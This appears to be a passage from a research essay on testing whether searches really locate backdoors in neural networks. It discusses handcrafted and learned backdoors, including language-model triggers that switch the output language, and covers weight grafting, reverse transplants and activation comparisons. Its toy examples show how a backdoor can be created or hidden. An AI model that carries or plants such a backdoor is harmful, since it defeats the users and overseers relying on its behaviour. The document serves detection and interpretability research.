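The researchers also hid a trained subnetwork with 1% of the weights in a VGG-16 image classifier, and edge-popup failed to find it. They attribute the failure to the algorithm because a good sparse subnetwork certainly existed.

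Fischer and Burkholz judged a search by the accuracy of the subnetwork and the share of weights it kept. A search for a backdoor's location also has to return the right weights. Suppose someone hides a backdoor in 100 of a network's 270,000 weights, and a search returns 140 weights, including 70 of the hidden ones. The search has found 70% of the backdoor, but half of the weights it returned are not part of the backdoor. A random choice of 140 weights would include an average of 0.05 hidden weights, so an overlap of five would be far better than chance but would still miss 95% of the backdoor.

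Csordás and colleagues tested their mask search on a case where they knew the answer. In their feedforward network for two separate additions, the masks for the two additions shared few weights, and they wanted to know whether the search could detect shared weights at all. They copied the input and output weights of one addition over those of the other, which made the two additions indistinguishable in the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost perfectly in those layers. This is good evidence that the search gives the same answer when the problem is the same. It doesn't show that the answer is right, because a search that always favored certain weights would also pass this test.

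### From planted backdoors to learned ones

The same kind of test for backdoors requires a backdoor whose location is already known. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) showed that people can write backdoors into chosen weights by hand, and these backdoors reached a 100% attack success rate on CIFAR-10.

A search that finds handmade backdoors might still fail on learned ones, because someone writing a backdoor by hand has reason to keep it compact and separate from the rest of the network, while training does not obviously favor such a design. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights that had learned harmless backdoors during their original training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. The researchers ran the models on fake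 triggers, replaced the activity of one attention head at a time with its average activity on the real trigger, and ranked the heads by how much this favored the other language. They repeated the ranking with ordinary French or German text in place of the trigger.

Between three and six of the top ten heads were the same in both rankings, far more than expected by chance. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger takes over parts the model already uses to choose a language. Deleting the shared heads had a large effect on German, but no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suggest that French is a default for these models, which were trained on a lot of it. If backdoors commonly reuse existing parts like this, a benchmark of separate, handmade backdoors would be too easy.

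Benchmarks for language model circuits have a similar limitation. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) notes that the tasks with known circuits are relatively simple because people built the circuits by hand. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared InterpBench, a collection with known circuits, with ordinary pretrained models. They took pairs of equally large circuits for the same task and counted how often the circuit that reproduced fewer of the model's answers on new text had the better standard score.

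| What replaced the signals outside the circuit | Wrong choices, InterpBench | Wrong choices, pretrained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals from other texts | 8.7% | 18.0% |
| Average signals | 12.0% | 27.6% |
| Zeros | 28.9% | 41.2% |

The score made more mistakes on the pretrained models in every case. The tasks and models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how the circuits arose.

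The errors with zeros matter most for pruning. On one InterpBench task, the score with zeros ranked an altered version of the known circuit above the known circuit itself in 71.7% of comparisons. On average, these altered circuits reproduced the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the known circuit. Geng and colleagues measured this while feeding the circuits signals from other texts, so some of the disagreement could come from using two kinds of replacement. But the known circuit reproduced 99.89% of the model's answers in that test, so the score with zeros was misleading here.

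Circuits that people have discovered are less reliable for checking a search's results than circuits that people have built. *MechRL* (2026) treats finding the components of a published circuit as evidence that a search has captured the real mechanism. But when Geng and colleagues tested the published circuit for completing Python documentation, it reproduced only 34% of the model's answers. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity.

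### Moving the weights into a clean network

A transplant puts the candidate weights into a clean network that works normally, instead of setting everything else to zero. If θₚ is the list of weights in the poisoned network and θ꜀ the list in the clean one, the new network has the weights

m⊙θₚ + (1−m)⊙θ꜀.

For example, if θₚ = (0.8, −0.1, 0.5), θ꜀ = (0.3, −0.2, 0.6) and m = (1, 0, 0), the new weights are (0.8, −0.2, 0.6). If the attack success rate rises and clean accuracy stays high, the transplanted weights are enough to give a normal network the backdoor. A network that always outputs the target class would fail this test because its clean accuracy would be low.

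The two networks have to match neuron by neuron. Networks trained from different random starting weights can have the same feature in different neurons, and a transplanted weight would then connect the wrong features. The simplest solution is to train two copies of a clean network, one on poisoned data and the other on the same data without the trigger.

In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (2023), Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues used this method, which they call *grafting*, to locate ordinary skills. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on each of 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. For each task, they then copied at most 0.01% of the fine-tuned weights (fewer than 8,500) into the original model, without retraining. With the larger training sets, accuracy on single-sentence tasks averaged 91.3%, compared with 92% for the fully fine-tuned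 models. On tasks about pairs of sentences, it averaged 80.9%, compared with 84.3%.

When Panigrahi and colleagues set the other weights to zero instead, they couldn't preserve the skills even by keeping 90% of the weights. A set of weights can therefore fail in isolation but still carry a skill when the other weights have their normal values.

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) disagree that normal surroundings make a better test. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, they argue that a circuit should work with everything else set to zero, because signals from similar texts can carry information about the answer. When they tested a circuit found by a method called ACDC this way, on a task with two possible names as answers, its accuracy was 51.6%, hardly better than guessing. Geng and colleagues found that ACDC circuits for this task reproduced 94.7% of the model's answers on average when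 signals from other texts replaced the excluded ones.

To find where the full network computes its backdoor, we should test a circuit under that network's conditions, where the signals outside the circuit are not zero. The worry about smuggling is still reasonable, so in a backdoor experiment the replacement signals should come from inputs without the trigger. Geng and colleagues also took 100 pairs of circuits that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals around them, which corrected the ranking in 96 cases. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same procedure reverses a correct ranking.

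Grafting can also distinguish weights that *could* learn a skill from weights that hold it. Training only the model's biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, taught it the tasks about as well as full fine-tuning did. But copying the biases from a fully fine-tuned model into the original did not transfer the skills. A Trojan ticket that learned its response during retraining might fail a transplant for the same reason.

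Even when a graft succeeds, the grafted weights don't account for all of the fine-tuned model's behavior. The grafted models' confidence matched their accuracy much better, which is useful in practice. Their average calibration error on single-sentence tasks was 2.5%, compared with 7.5% for the fine-tuned models.

A failed graft is hard to interpret. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned with AdamW, a common training algorithm, they found no good sparse grafts for single tasks unless they penalized changes to the weights. The models had still learned the tasks, perhaps through small changes to many weights.

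### How a transplant can create a backdoor

The grafting results share a weakness with other learned masks, because Panigrahi and colleagues chose each mask to make the grafted model do well. They started from the weights that fine-tuning changed most and adjusted the selection by gradient descent. At high sparsity, the adjusted selections did much better than the most-changed weights alone or a random choice, so the search contributed substantially to the grafted model's performance.

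A search like this could create a backdoor from two clean networks. Suppose someone trains a copy of a street-sign classifier a little longer on clean images. When a yellow square appears, four of the resulting weight changes shift the score for "speed limit" by +3, +2, −3 and −2 points. These cancel, so neither network responds to the square. Suppose also that the effects add up and that forcing the answer takes more than 3 points but no more than 5. A search can then create a backdoor by transplanting only the first two changes, which add 5 points when the square appears.

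One safeguard is to choose the mask before the transplant and not adjust it afterwards. If the search has to optimize the transplant itself, researchers can repeat the search as a control, using the same budget and a clean donor that had the same amount of training.

A winning Trojan ticket's mask already identifies roughly 140 weights to test. One could train a clean twin of the dense network, copy the *dense* network's values for those weights into it, and measure the attack success rate. A high rate would be much better evidence than the ticket's own score, because neither retraining nor a collapse to the target class could explain it.

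The reverse transplant is also informative. It gives the candidate weights their clean values inside the poisoned network:

(1−m)⊙θₚ + m⊙θ꜀.

If the trigger stops working when those weights are replaced with values that work in a normal network, the dense network depended on what the weights had learned. Using such values makes this test gentler than deletion. Both tests can still give misleading results if the network has spare routes or if the change shifts the class scores generally.

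Transplants locate what poisoned training changed, which may be only a small part of what the backdoor uses. A clean network may already have neurons that detect yellow squares, and poisoned training may only have connected them to "speed limit". Transplanting those few connections into the clean network would transfer the backdoor, even though the clean network's own neurons would do most of the backdoor's computation.

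Published backdoor transplants change weights across the whole network. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) defines a backdoor vector as the difference between each weight's backdoored and clean values. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) extracted a similar vector from a model trained on ImageNet and used it to remove the same kind of attack from models trained on two other datasets. This suggests that the attack changes different models in similar ways, but it isn't evidence that the change is confined to a few weights. Nobody seems to have published a transplant of only the weights that a search identified in a poisoned network.

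### Comparing activity inside the two networks

A subnetwork and a dense network can give the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose a trigger consists of two bright pixels, p and q, which both equal 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Neuron A receives p with weight +1 and q with weight −1. Neuron B receives only q, with weight +1. Each neuron passes on its sum if it is positive, and each unit of activity adds 4 to the target class's score. A search then deletes everything except the path from p through A.

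| Network and image | Neuron A | Neuron B | Points for the target class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either network, no trigger | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dense network, trigger | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Subnetwork, trigger | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The outputs agree on every image in the table, but the dense network responds to the trigger through B and the subnetwork through A. We can detect this difference by recording how much the trigger changes each neuron's activity in both networks. The changes in (A, B) are (0, 1) in the dense network and (1, 0) in the subnetwork, so no neuron responds to the trigger in both. In a real network, this comparison is most informative in the middle layers. Even if the two networks compute the backdoor differently, their activity can be similar in the first layer, where the kept weights connect to the same pixels, and near the output, where both networks have to favor the target class.

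A neuron can respond to the trigger without affecting the answer, so matching activity isn't enough. We also need to change the activity inside the dense network. On a triggered image, we give one neuron the value it has when the trigger is absent. Doing this to B removes all 4 points, so the dense network uses B. Doing it to A changes nothing, because A was already at 0.

The inserted values should come from the dense network, not from the subnetwork. Copying A's value from the subnetwork would set A to 1 in the dense network on an ordinary image, which adds 4 points. A would then look like part of the backdoor, even though the full trigger never switches it on in the dense network.

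In a simpler check, Csordás and colleagues masked roughly half of a network's layers, left the others complete, and tested whether the two halves still worked together. In most cases accuracy dropped only slightly, which suggests that masking hadn't changed the computation much. The exception was a large feedforward network with its early layers masked. The researchers suspect that this network combined several pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half. A smaller version of the network did not have this problem.

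In the two-pixel example, the target class's score depends on which half of the network we mask. If we mask only the first layer, A is on, B is off, and the target class still gets 4 points. If we mask only the output layer, B is on but has lost its connection, so the target class gets none. We can detect this difference by testing both halves, as Csordás and colleagues did.

Researchers can also trace a backdoor in the unpruned model. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, did this for the French trigger in the 8-billion-weight model. They replaced the trigger with noise, restored the original activity of one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

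No early attention head restored more than about 3%, and the ten best together accounted for 20–25%. The feedforward block in the last layer restored about 63%. In the layers between, a classifier trained to recognize French from the model's activity mostly detected no French, but corrupting the activity at the last word position in any layer stopped the trigger from working. Looking only for French-like activity would therefore have missed the backdoor there. The corruption also damaged the model's other abilities, so the position carries much more than the backdoor.

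Restoring a component and removing it can give different results. Restoring the attention output of layer 17 brought back 22% of the trigger's effect, but switching it off did not reduce the effect enough to establish its role. Both tests are therefore worth running on any candidate subnetwork.

### Choosing among the tests

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and testing circuits, reports its measures separately because they can disagree. Reporting backdoor tests separately also makes sense, since they support different claims. None of the tests rules out that another set of weights could do equally well, so a claim of *exclusive location* also requires repeated searches.

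| Test | Claim it supports | What can still pass it | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searching for a planted backdoor | None directly, but it shows how often the search finds the right weights | A search that finds compact, handmade backdoors but misses learned ones | Many backdoored networks, with a search in each |
| Moving the candidate weights into a clean network | Sufficiency, in normal surroundings | A mask that combines changes that cancelled out in the donor | A matching clean network, and a second search with a clean donor |
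| Giving the candidate weights their clean values in the poisoned network | Use, and the necessity part of exclusive location | Clean values that weaken the target class on every image | A matching clean network, and measurements of class scores |
| Comparing activity, then changing it in the dense network | Use | An unused path that unnatural values switch on | Full access to the network's activity, and separate runs for each part |
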